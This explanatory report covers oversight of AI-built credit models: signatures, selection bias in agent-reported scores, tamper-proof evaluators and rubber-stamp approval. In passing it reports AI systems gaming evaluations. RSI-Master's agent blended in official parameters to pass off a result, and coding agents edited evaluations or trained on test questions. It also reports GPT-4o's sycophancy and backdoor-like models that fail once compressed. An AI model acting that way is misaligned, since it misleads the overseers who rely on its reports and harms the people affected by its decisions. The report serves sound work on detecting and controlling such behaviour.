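Even this would miss some changes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that models depend on software libraries and hardware drivers, which current checks on model files don't cover. The lender can also sign the software package that runs the model, but it has to trust the computer the package runs on.

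### Compressed copies

Organisations often compress a large model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The compressed files have different hashes, so the approval for the original doesn't cover them. Signing the copy identifies whoever made it but doesn't prove that it came from the approved model.

One remedy is to repeat the compression and compare the files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and confirm an exact match. In particular, none recorded the full build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to build the compression software. These details can change the compressed parameters even when everyone involved is honest.

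The result is due more to poor records than to a technical barrier. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files from four collections that disclosed most of their inputs. Once they supplied the missing compiler setting and the detailed compression recipe, they reproduced seven exactly on a common type of processor. In a separate test on one model, the setting that made results agree across machines did not measurably affect quality.

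Sharif suggests a looser check that would record how far each layer of the compressed model departs from the original and reject unusually large differences. Liu and Tsai found that a small, targeted edit escaped the statistical checks of this kind that they tested. Exact reproduction is stronger, but it cannot detect a model designed to behave well at full size and badly once compressed, because the fault appears even when nobody tampers with the compression. The lender should therefore treat a compressed copy as a new candidate, with its own tests and approval.

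### A valid signature on a bad model

CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If an approver signs a faulty model, the deployment service will still load it.

CoSAI goes too far, however, when it claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". Signed records can help a company show that someone else altered its model, but they can also help a rejected loan applicant show that the lender approved the model that treated them unfairly, and who approved it.

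The signature also does not show that the approver read the evaluation report. The approval contains the report's hash, but software can compute that hash without anyone opening the report. An auditor can use the hash to identify which report the approver had a duty to examine, but needs other evidence to determine whether they did.

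## How can an approver trust test results that an AI system produced?

The agent that trained version 305 may also have written the test code, run it on past borrowers and drafted the summary in the evaluation report that the approver receives. If so, the tests may share the agent's mistakes, and its best score is likely to be too high an estimate of the model's performance, even if every number in the report is accurate.

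### How picking the best score inflates it

Suppose again that all 200 of the lender's candidates would classify 80% of future applicants correctly. With 1,600 past borrowers per test, chance lifted the best score to about 82.7%. Statisticians call this selection bias, and its size depends on the precision of each test and the number of candidates. If the agent tests each candidate on 6,400 borrowers instead, the standard deviation of each score's random error falls to √(0.8 × 0.2 / 6,400), or 0.5 percentage points. The largest of 200 normally distributed errors is on average 2.75 standard deviations above zero, so the winning score will on average overstate the model's quality by

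0.5 × 2.75 ≈ 1.4 points

The agent would then report about 81.4%. An approver can get an upper limit on the overstatement without looking up the 2.75. If N candidates have normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the expected overstatement is at most

σ√(2 ln N)

which is 1.6 points for the lender. To see why, call the largest error M and take any positive number t. Since M is one of the N errors, exp(tM) cannot exceed the sum of exp(t × error) over all the candidates. Each term in that sum averages exp(t²σ²/2), so exp(tM) averages at most N × exp(t²σ²/2). The exponential curve bends upward, which means that exp(t × the average of M) is no larger than the average of exp(tM). Taking logarithms gives

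average of M ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ, and there it equals σ√(2 ln N).

The limit doesn't require the errors to be independent, so it also holds if the agent tests every candidate on the same borrowers. Similar models then tend to score too high or too low together, which reduces the bias. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75, the 1.4 points would shrink to 0.7.

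Testing ten times as many candidates would raise the bias only from 1.4 to about 1.7 points, while testing each candidate on a quarter as many borrowers would double it to 2.8. An approver needs to know both the number of candidates and the number of borrowers each was tested on to judge a score.

Choosing the top scorer is still worthwhile when the candidates differ in true quality. If that quality also varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the winner would score about 1.9 points above the average candidate, and roughly half of that lead would reflect higher true quality.

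### Fresh test data, and how it wears out

The lender can correct the estimate by testing the winner on borrowers whose data wasn't used to choose it. Luck on the first sample doesn't carry over to the second, so the new score will average 80%. With 6,400 new borrowers, the score will still have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

A fresh test set loses this advantage if the lender keeps using it to choose between models. At five models a week, the lender would have 200 scores on the same borrowers after 40 weeks. Picking the model with the best score could bring back as much as the original 1.4 points of bias. An agent that sees the scores can build up this bias faster by keeping each small change that scored well by chance and building the next model on it, so the chance gains add up.

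The lender can slow this down by telling the agent only whether a model passed, and by logging every use of the test set. It also gains new test borrowers each month as more loans end. After a fixed number of uses, it can replace the test set and release the old one for training.

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this bias in a real search. Four copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 104 hours to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model not yet trained to follow instructions. The agents requested 255 full evaluations, covering 174 versions of the model. From the second day, they also re-evaluated 23 of their best versions. For 19 of the 23, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The first scores were too high by 0.4 points on average and by 1.1 at most.

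These repeats used the same questions, so they could reveal only luck in how the model answered. The team needed different questions to detect luck in which questions the test contained.

### Tests the agent cannot change

Athanor's evaluator grades answers by fixed rules and runs outside the area where the agents can edit files. The agents could request scores on a development suite of six tasks, covering mathematics, logic, code, knowledge, instruction following and multi-step actions. A second suite tested the same six abilities with different material, and the agents didn't know it existed. Before the search began, the researchers set the rule that they would choose the final model by its score on the development suite and take the result from the hidden suite.

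The hidden suite largely confirmed the improvement. On the development suite, the agents' chosen model rose from 16.1 to 66.1, compared with 66.4 for the official instruction-following version of the same model. On the hidden suite, it rose from 8.7 to 46.7, compared with 48.0 for the official version. The 95% confidence interval for the difference on the hidden suite runs from −4.0 to +1.3 points, so this result doesn't show which model is better. In a later measurement that allowed longer answers, the agents' model scored slightly higher than the official version on both suites, again by less than the margin of error.

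The averages hide large differences between the tasks. On the development suite, the agents' model scored 98.9 on multi-step actions against the official version's 82.4, but 63.4 on logic against 80.4. Excluding the action task, its average trailed the official version's by 3.7 points on the development suite and 4.2 on the hidden one. The overall score would have badly misled an approver who wanted the model for logical reasoning. For the lender, an average over all applicants could similarly hide poor results for people with irregular incomes.

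An approver also learns little about the training data from hidden tests. Zhou and colleagues found that the agents often caught problems with the format and length of their data but rarely checked whether the answers in it were correct. One agent noticed that some answers looked "like noise" and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it. The result also comes from a single search with one kind of agent.

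*EvoCast* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same separation to the decision about which model to keep. Its AI agents, which run on the language model MiniMax-M3, propose changes to forecasting models and write the code. Ordinary programs with fixed rules then check that the agent edited only permitted files, train and score the model, and determine whether it replaces the current best. The dataset, error measure and training limits stay the same throughout.

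In EvoCast, a candidate model must beat the current best over several random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of training, such as the model's starting parameters. If a candidate wins once but fails this requirement, EvoCast records it as "unstable" and doesn't promote it. The agent can use the result to guide later work, but it can't get around the rule by arguing for the candidate.

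In trials, EvoCast reduced the squared forecasting error of its starting model by 2.0% on air quality, 12.1% on pedestrian numbers in Melbourne and 8.7% on electricity use at a steel plant. The main comparison used one random seed, but on the pedestrian task, an average over three seeds gave almost the same error.

Xu and colleagues also ran the pedestrian task without limits on which files the agent could edit. The agent strayed into unrelated code, and after 20 rounds it had found nothing good enough to replace the starting model. The run took 10.8 hours instead of 4.6 and cost $7.88 instead of $0.78. This result supports restricting what an agent can edit, but it comes from a single task, and the run didn't test whether the agent would tamper with the evaluator.

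Running several seeds removes luck in training, but a model can still beat its rivals on every seed because it suits one particular set of test data. The paper doesn't make clear whether EvoCast's promotion rule uses the same test data as the final results. If it does, those results carry some selection bias no matter how many seeds the programs ran.

### Checking how the agent got the score

A model can earn a real score on a sound test and still not be what its author claims. *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that was supposed to improve a model's medical answers through training. Instead, the system blended in parameters from the official finished version, at a 20% share, and submitted the mixture. A hidden test would have confirmed the score, and the shortcut was visible only in the record of where the parameters came from.

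RSI-Master divides experimental work among three kinds of AI agent. Workers run experiments, Reviewers examine them, and a Main Agent decides what to try next. All of them must act through permitted operations that record every dataset, setting, model version and result. Workers see overall scores but not the protected test questions. Reviewers can open the training samples, settings and detailed results themselves, so they don't have to rely on a Worker's summary.

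RSI-Master averaged 54.5 points on PostTrainBench, a set of seven tasks in which agents have 12 hours per run to train a small language model. The best rival system averaged 46.5, and RSI-Master without its Reviewer averaged 44.7. Two of the seven tasks account for about two-thirds of the drop from removing the Reviewer. The Reviewer also suggested what to try next, so the gain reflects better-directed research as well as better checking.

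Du and colleagues also counted how often agents broke the rules, for example by changing the evaluation or training on test questions. The table gives the share of submissions with at least one recorded violation. All the systems ran on the same language model, Kimi-K3.

| System | Free to act | Limited to permitted operations |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 32.9% | 10.5% |
| Claude Code | 8.2% | 4.7% |
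| RSI-Master | Not tested | 0.0% |

Limiting the operations helped a great deal but didn't eliminate violations in the two general-purpose systems. The count of zero may also be too low. OpenAI's GPT-6 searched the records for violations, and human experts rechecked every case it flagged. The experts could correct false alarms, but they would not have found violations that GPT-6 missed.

RSI-Master returns the accepted version with the highest score and does not correct for the selection bias this creates. For one mathematics test, the researchers report the best score they observed, not an average of repeated runs. An approver would need a fresh test of the returned version.

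### Tests with real users

*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a much larger search at Meta. Over 31 days, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained 1,097 variations of a model that ranks search suggestions and kept 325 of the changes. To distinguish improvements from random variation, each round also included a training run called a "variance probe". The agents kept a change if it reduced a weighted measure of prediction error by at least 0.0005 compared with the probe.

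The engineers had set this threshold from the average difference between earlier probe runs, which is lenient. If differences between identical runs follow a normal distribution and average 0.0005 in size, a change with no effect would pass about 21% of the time, so about 230 of 1,097 such changes would pass. Many of the 325 accepted changes were surely real improvements, since the error fell from 0.6611 to 0.6388 overall, but their number is weak evidence by itself. Li and colleagues say these acceptances should be read as decisions about where to search next. The agents later reversed one accepted change after 18 further experiments showed it was harmful.

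The agents scored all the candidates on the same evaluation data, which could make that data less reliable, as described above. The researchers acknowledge that they have not discussed this danger concretely. Their main protection was to test the final model on users for more than a week, with one group receiving suggestions from the old model and another from the new one. The new model increased the number of searches by 0.23%, with a 95% margin of error of 0.15 percentage points.

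The live test result is stronger evidence than any of the 325 acceptances, because the agents could not base their selections on these users' behaviour. The test also showed that suggestions appeared more slowly with the new model. The agents had optimised only for prediction quality, so an approver could not have learned of the delay from their scores. In an earlier version of the system, the score rewarded trivially easy predictions, and higher scores did not reliably lead to better results for users.

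Li and colleagues recommend mandatory online or holdout verification of agents' claims, lasting records of every experiment, and a person accountable for the result. An online test at the lender would affect people's loans, so it needs approval before it begins. A safer first step is to let the candidate score incoming applications while the current model makes the decisions. This would show whether the candidate is fast enough and how often its decisions would differ from the current model's. It cannot show whether applicants the current model rejects would have repaid, because they never receive a loan.

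### What an AI validator adds to ordinary automation

The lender might also use an AI agent to help its approvers examine models. In April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced most of SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which does not cover generative or agentic AI. Banks therefore have to set their own controls for AI tools that assist with effective challenge.

They also have to find out whether such a tool helps. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) points out that comparing an AI-assisted team with a manual one overstates the agent's contribution, because the assisted team usually also gets digital records and automatic tests that would have caught many errors without an agent.

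He proposes two comparisons. A bank would first compare its current practice with an automated workflow that uses no language model. It would then add one agent task to that workflow and credit the agent only with faults the automatic tests had not already reported. If the agent finds a fault that an ordinary program could check for, the bank would add that check to the workflow before the next round, so the agent gets credit for that kind of fault only once.

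Ahmadi Achachlouei tried the scoring method on six versions of an invented credit scorecard, with five faults planted among them. The automatic tests reported three, including a wrong parameter that turned a rejection into an acceptance. They missed the other two, which were a group of borrowers with 45 defaults where the model expected 20, and a study that lacked the evidence to tell whether a feature affected some groups unfairly.

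Five simple scripts then played the part of AI validators. One gave ideal answers, one repeated the automatic tests' findings, one asked for more evidence every time, one reported harmless differences as faults, and one believed whatever the developer had written. The last four got the same score under conventional scoring. Each handled four of the six cases correctly and found three of the five faults, all of which the automatic tests had already reported. Under the stricter scoring, only the ideal script found anything new. Three of the others also did measurable harm. For example, one made 12 unnecessary requests for evidence, and another raised false alarms on 9 of 14 harmless differences.

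When he added an automatic check for defaults within each group, the workflow found four of the five faults by itself. The script that only repeated the workflow's findings then appeared to find four as well, though nobody had changed it.

The study used no real AI agent, so it did not measure how much of the gain comes from automation and how much from an agent. In its invented cases, plain automation found three of the five faults, then four, and an agent could at most have found the rest. The proportions at a real bank could be very different. The planned pilot would use 24 agent outputs and two independent human validators, which is enough to test whether the method is workable but not whether an agent is safe. Even if an agent made no mistakes in 12 independent cases, its true failure rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 independent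 cases without a failure.

Tests written by the person whose work they check can pass even when the work has defects, as happened in the study itself. Three successive early versions of the evaluation software passed all of their own checks (15, 41 and 62) but contained nine defects in total. In one version, the comparison program never ran the model it was supposed to examine, so every comparison passed.

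### Does a second AI reviewer add independence?

Suppose the lender's agent has a 30% chance of overlooking a certain fault in version 305, and an AI reviewer has the same chance. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. If the mistakes have a correlation of r, the chance is

0.3² + r × 0.3 × 0.7

At the average correlation of 0.21 that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured among ten AI judges, this comes to about 13%. At a correlation of 0.6, it is 22%. If the reviewer always makes the same mistakes as the agent, the second review catches none of them.

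Two copies of one model may well be near the upper end of that range. In Athanor, all four copies of Claude chose the same public dataset as their main source within the first hour, and it supplied 76 to 87% of the public data in their first training mixtures. None ran a controlled comparison with another dataset. If one copy had reviewed another's training plan, it would probably have found the choice reasonable. A model from a different developer may share fewer habits, but it may still have been trained on much of the same text.

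A reviewer that runs on the same base model as the system it checks can still be useful if it sees different evidence. RSI-Master's Reviewers apparently run on the same language model as its Workers, but they can examine records the Workers cannot see. A copy of the lender's agent that opened the raw repayment records might notice that the test code miscounts late payments, which a different model could not detect from the finished report alone.

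Access doesn't help when the shared instructions are wrong. In the invented scorecard study, two programs calculated the same credit score, but Ahmadi Achachlouei notes that both could contain the same mistake because one author wrote them from one specification. The lender should give its reviewer the loan contracts and its own written definition of falling behind, and withhold the agent's interpretation until the reviewer has reached a result. It can estimate r by giving the agent and the reviewer the same models with known faults and counting how often they miss the same ones. Until then, it should treat the AI review as an additional search for faults, not as the independent check that an approval depends on.

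### The approver's file

An approver with an hour per model cannot reconstruct a week of experiments, so the file must be short, and its most important parts must come from sources the agent does not control. It should contain at least the following.

| Evidence | What the file should contain | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | The data, code and settings behind the model, and any earlier model whose parameters it uses | The build service's signed records |
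| Number of candidates tried | Every candidate the agent scored, including discarded ones and earlier weeks' candidates scored on the same data, with the size of each test sample | The evaluation service's log |
| Untouched test results | Scores on borrowers the agent never had access to, broken down by group, with margins of error and the number of times anyone has used the set | An evaluation service the agent cannot change |
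| Known failures | Groups the model handles badly, failed checks, unstable results, and checks that someone planned but never ran | The agent, the automatic tests and any reviewer |
| Independent rerun | A new evaluation of the exact signed files, using test code that none of the model's authors wrote | A validator who is not an author |

The rerun has to start from the original repayment records, because running the agent's test code again would only confirm the agent's arithmetic. For its most important models, the lender could also retrain the model from the recorded data and code to check that the lineage is accurate.

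Suppose the agent reports that version 305 scores 81.4%. The log lists 200 candidates, each tested on 6,400 borrowers, so the approver knows that luck alone could account for the 1.4 points above 80%. On the untouched borrowers, version 305 scores 80.2% and the lender's current model scores 80.1%. The approver should refuse version 305 unless it has some other advantage, such as assessing applicants with irregular incomes more accurately.

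## Why does approval become a rubber stamp?

The lender's approvers can have their own accounts, well-protected keys and a file of independent evidence, and still approve a model without seriously considering whether to refuse it. A rubber stamp is an approval given without any examination that could have led to refusal. The approver may not have examined the model at all, or may have examined it thoroughly even though nothing they found could have stopped its release. Lazy or dishonest approvers do this, but ordinary working conditions can lead conscientious ones to do it too.

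### Fifty models in ten hours

Suppose the lending team lets the agent submit fifty models a week instead of five. The approvers still have ten hours, so the time for each model falls from two hours to 12 minutes. Suppose also that 10% of submissions have a serious defect, and that the approvers catch 80% of the defective models when they have two hours but only 30% when they have 12 minutes. These rates are assumptions, not measurements. The number of defective models that the lender approves each week is

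models submitted × share defective × share of defects missed

| | Five submissions a week | Fifty submissions a week |
|---|---|---|
| Time per model | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| Defective models submitted | 0.5 | 5 |
| Share of defective models caught | 80% | 30% |
| Defective models approved | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Share of all submissions approved | 92% | 97% |

If the lender activates every model it approves, the number of defective models it activates rises from one every ten weeks to 3.5 a week, a 35-fold increase. The larger number of submissions accounts for a factor of 10, and the weaker examination for a factor of 3.5.

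The approvers could instead examine five models a week properly and leave the other 45 waiting. But the lending team would notice the backlog immediately, while a defect that the approvers missed might show up only after a year of unpaid loans. This gives the approvers a strong reason to shorten their reviews.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer with AI. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests and a panel of 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

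The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The researchers called a human review substantive if the reviewer wrote a comment, and a silent approval if not. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% to 21% of pull requests, and silent approvals stayed at about 50%.

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while silently approving roughly twice as many as before, which suggests that reviewers hadn't stopped caring. We would expect this pattern if they could closely examine only a limited number of changes and approved most of the extra ones without comment. Some silent approvals surely followed a careful reading of good code, so the figures don't show how many were rubber stamps.

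He and colleagues also found no sudden drop in quality. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. But these measures miss many defects and outages, as well as code that is hard to maintain. The company offered unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so its experience may not be typical.

Reviewers at this company don't seem to have trusted code more because AI wrote it. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the company's AI label were about as likely to get a human review as the others. The labeled ones also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. The growing load on reviewers is a better explanation for the overall decline.

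Evidence from open-source projects also suggests that review depends on who submits the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% for this group in early 2024, before any agent use was detectable, so agents can't account for the whole difference.

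Other studies of AI-written code seem to disagree about how carefully people review it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review, and that those from people with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny than those from core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Both findings could be true if people skip many reviews but put more effort into the ones they do.

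### A system that is usually right

More time doesn't help if the approver uses it to confirm what the agent has already concluded. People tend to rely too much on automated systems, which researchers call automation bias and studied in aviation, medicine and the military long before AI agents existed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces one part of the problem to Bainbridge's 1983 work on the irony of automation. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared to step in when it fails.

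According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of this research distinguished complacency (relying on automated advice) from bias (adopting the advice without checking it independently). They explained both by how people divide their limited attention. If the lender's approvers have fifty models to examine and other work to do, they will give less attention to an agent that has rarely been wrong.

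*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. At the lender, an approver could accept the agent's false claim that a model treats people with irregular incomes fairly, or could overlook a fault because the agent's report doesn't mention it. Errors of omission are especially likely when the report determines what the approver looks at.

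*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a strict measure of automation bias that Goddard and colleagues proposed in their 2012 review. It counts only the cases in which someone first reaches the right answer but changes it after seeing wrong advice, so it excludes mistakes people would have made anyway. The paper also notes that findings conflict on whether time pressure makes the bias worse, and that people can show it even when they have only one task. The fall from 80% to 30% in the lender's example is therefore plausible, but automation bias doesn't guarantee it.

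The habit of relying on a good system is hard to break because it is usually reasonable. If the agent submitted five models a week and 1% were defective, the approvers would see a defective one about once every 20 weeks. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 99% of the time. The approvers could work carefully for months and find nothing, and a manager might well question the ten hours a week they spend on reviews.

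An approver may make better decisions with an AI system's help without being much of a check on that system. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In a separate randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate.

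People are also less likely to correct an AI system when correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI assistance. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The lender's registry similarly makes rejecting a model more work than approving it, because an approver has to give a reason only for a rejection.

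Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of how well people catch dangerous requests. 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the agent, and researchers replaced one permission request per tester with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline compares different people at different points in their sessions.

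The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, because they were not working on their own code. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing many of these requests with an automatic check it had developed. A permission request takes seconds to answer, while a model review should take hours. The low detection rate is still good evidence that people can miss even an obvious danger among many routine requests, but it is not an estimate of how many faulty models an approver would miss.

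### What an approval rate can and cannot show

In everyday use, people approve nearly everything Claude Code asks to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission requests, and the company's August 2026 article put the figure at 97%. Anthropic concluded from the higher figure that many users were probably approving requests by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that approval has become a rubber stamp, because most of the requests may have been safe. If 3% of commands deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. In the lender's example, a perfect approver would approve 90% of submissions, careful approvers approve 92%, and hurried ones approve 97%. The approval rate is only five percentage points higher under hurried review than under careful review, but the share of defects that get through rises from 20% to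 70%. The approval rate would also rise if an agent submitted fewer defective models and people reviewed them just as carefully.

Anthropic has somewhat better evidence that users approve permission requests reflexively, because users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They are clearly willing to refuse when asked about the direction of the work. But they may reject a plan because they want a different result, while a permission request usually concerns one small step toward a result they have already accepted. The comparison suggests that people think more about plans, but it can't show how many permission requests they should have refused.

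The approval rate also leaves out commands that users are no longer asked to approve. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all approval requests. If someone tires of approving the same harmless command and makes a rule for it, their approval rate may fall, because the remaining requests are riskier on average.

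To judge an approval process, the lender needs to know how many of the refused models were defective and how many defective models were approved. In the Cybernews article, Cao, the Tufts professor who warned about engineers becoming rubber stamps, suggests measuring how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be.

### Evidence the approver cannot interpret

Suppose the agent attaches 300 pages of charts, logs and test results to version 305. Every page may be accurate, but an approver with two hours must choose which to read, and will probably begin with the agent's summary. Mitchell and colleagues point out that overseers of AI agents face large amounts of dense information from many sources, and that the agents produce it faster than people can meaningfully review it. Even a simple question, such as why an agent changed its plan, can be practically impossible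 to answer from these records.

People then fall back on signs that are easier to check. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other users take fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. At the lender, an approver who has mainly examined a tidy report with every box ticked may feel they have examined the model.

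Explanations from the agent may not solve this. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI systems that were wrong. Explanations reduced that reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. If the agent explains that version 305 rejects an applicant because of three missed payments, the approver can look up the payments. If it explains that "income stability" accounts for 31% of the decision, the approver may find this reassuring but be unable to check it. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased recommendations.

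Approvers may also lose the skills they need. Someone who built credit models for ten years knows how a late payment gets into the records and what can go wrong on the way. After several years of only reading agents' reports, they may forget some of this, and a successor who has never built a model may not know it at all. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people who use AI heavily become less skilled and less vigilant, though they describe some of it as early. Their article is a position paper with no new experiment. The evidence supports concern about approvers' skills over the coming years more than any estimate of how fast those skills will decline.

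Mitchell and colleagues also warn that training can reinforce poor oversight. If the lender trained its agent to produce models that approvers accept, every careless approval would teach the agent that the model was good enough. The agent might get better at writing persuasive reports but not at building credit models, and the approvers' growing confidence in it would be unjustified.

### GPT-4o and objections that could not block a release

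Sometimes people notice that something is wrong and the release goes ahead anyway. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. The update did well in the company's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it. The company had to weigh good results against a vague objection, and it decided to release the update.

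By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later acknowledged that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

The user trial was probably less independent than it looked. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI also uses such ratings to evaluate models in these trials. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, training would make the model more agreeable, and this would look like an improvement in the trial. The expert testers used a different standard, which may be why they noticed something the measurements didn't show.

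OpenAI's testers could report that a model felt wrong, but they apparently had no power to block its launch. OpenAI considered their concerns and could have withheld the update, so its decision was not strictly a rubber stamp. Its launch-blocking safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while it used tests of deception and hallucination more to track progress. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is people's impressions.

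The case is weak evidence on the other causes of rubber-stamping, because OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that reviewers had too little time and doesn't describe an AI agent producing the update. One bad release also doesn't show that the testers should always prevail. To judge that, one would also need to know how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

### Cigna and the pressure to sign quickly

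Approvers who have the authority to refuse may still have little reason to do so. The software company that He and colleagues studied measured its success by the number of pull requests merged. A reviewer who spent an afternoon finding a reason to refuse one would have improved the product but not helped the company meet its target. At the lender, refusing a model delays the lending team, and nobody sees the losses that a good refusal prevents.

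In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported an extreme example of fast approval at Cigna, a large US health insurer. Cigna used a system called PxDx, which checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on the list of those for which the company considers a test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, a company doctor can sign a denial of payment. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in ten seconds. Each month, the company gave its doctors a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

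Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a lawsuit by some of its customers, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). They said that doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that Cigna designed the process to speed up the approval of covered services. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

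ProPublica also reported a figure that doesn't depend on the disputed average: a company scorecard credited one doctor with 121,000 denials in January and February 2022. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, each denial would have taken less than ten seconds on average. Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the scorecard, so the count may need some explanation. Ten seconds could be enough to compare two codes with a familiar policy, but not to read a patient's medical records. The central disagreement is therefore about how much the doctors had to examine.

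In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed the customers' claim for benefits under their plans but allowed some of them to pursue claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), his reasons included Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate whether care was necessary. In August 2026 the parties were still questioning witnesses, as they wrote in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) asking for more time. The trial was then scheduled for November 2027.

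If the customers' account is correct, a company can keep requiring a professional's signature while removing the examination that gave the signature its value. But the case is an imperfect guide to model approval. PxDx applies a fixed list, so Cigna can argue that its policy had settled most of the medical question before the doctor saw the claim. No comparable list determines whether a new credit model is fit for use, so the lender's approvers would have a much weaker excuse for signing in seconds. ProPublica's figures also don't show how many of the denials were wrong.

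### Signers who rely on one another

An organisation that worries about rubber stamps may ask for a second signature. If each of the lender's two approvers misses 20% of defective models and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But suppose that half the time, the second approver sees the first one's signature and simply adds their own. In those cases the pair misses everything the first approver missed, so the overall share is

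0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%

The second signature still lowers the miss rate, but by eight percentage points instead of the expected 16. The registry would list two names either way, so an auditor couldn't tell from it which approvals were independent.

The first approver may also take less care because they expect the second to catch any mistakes. If this raised each approver's own rate of misses to 40%, and the second still followed the first half the time, the pair would miss

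0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 16% = 28%

This is worse than the 20% that one careful approver would miss alone.

Two reviewers can also miss the same things without copying each other. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and human testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed. Requiring approval from both the check and a person would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. The dangers that the check missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

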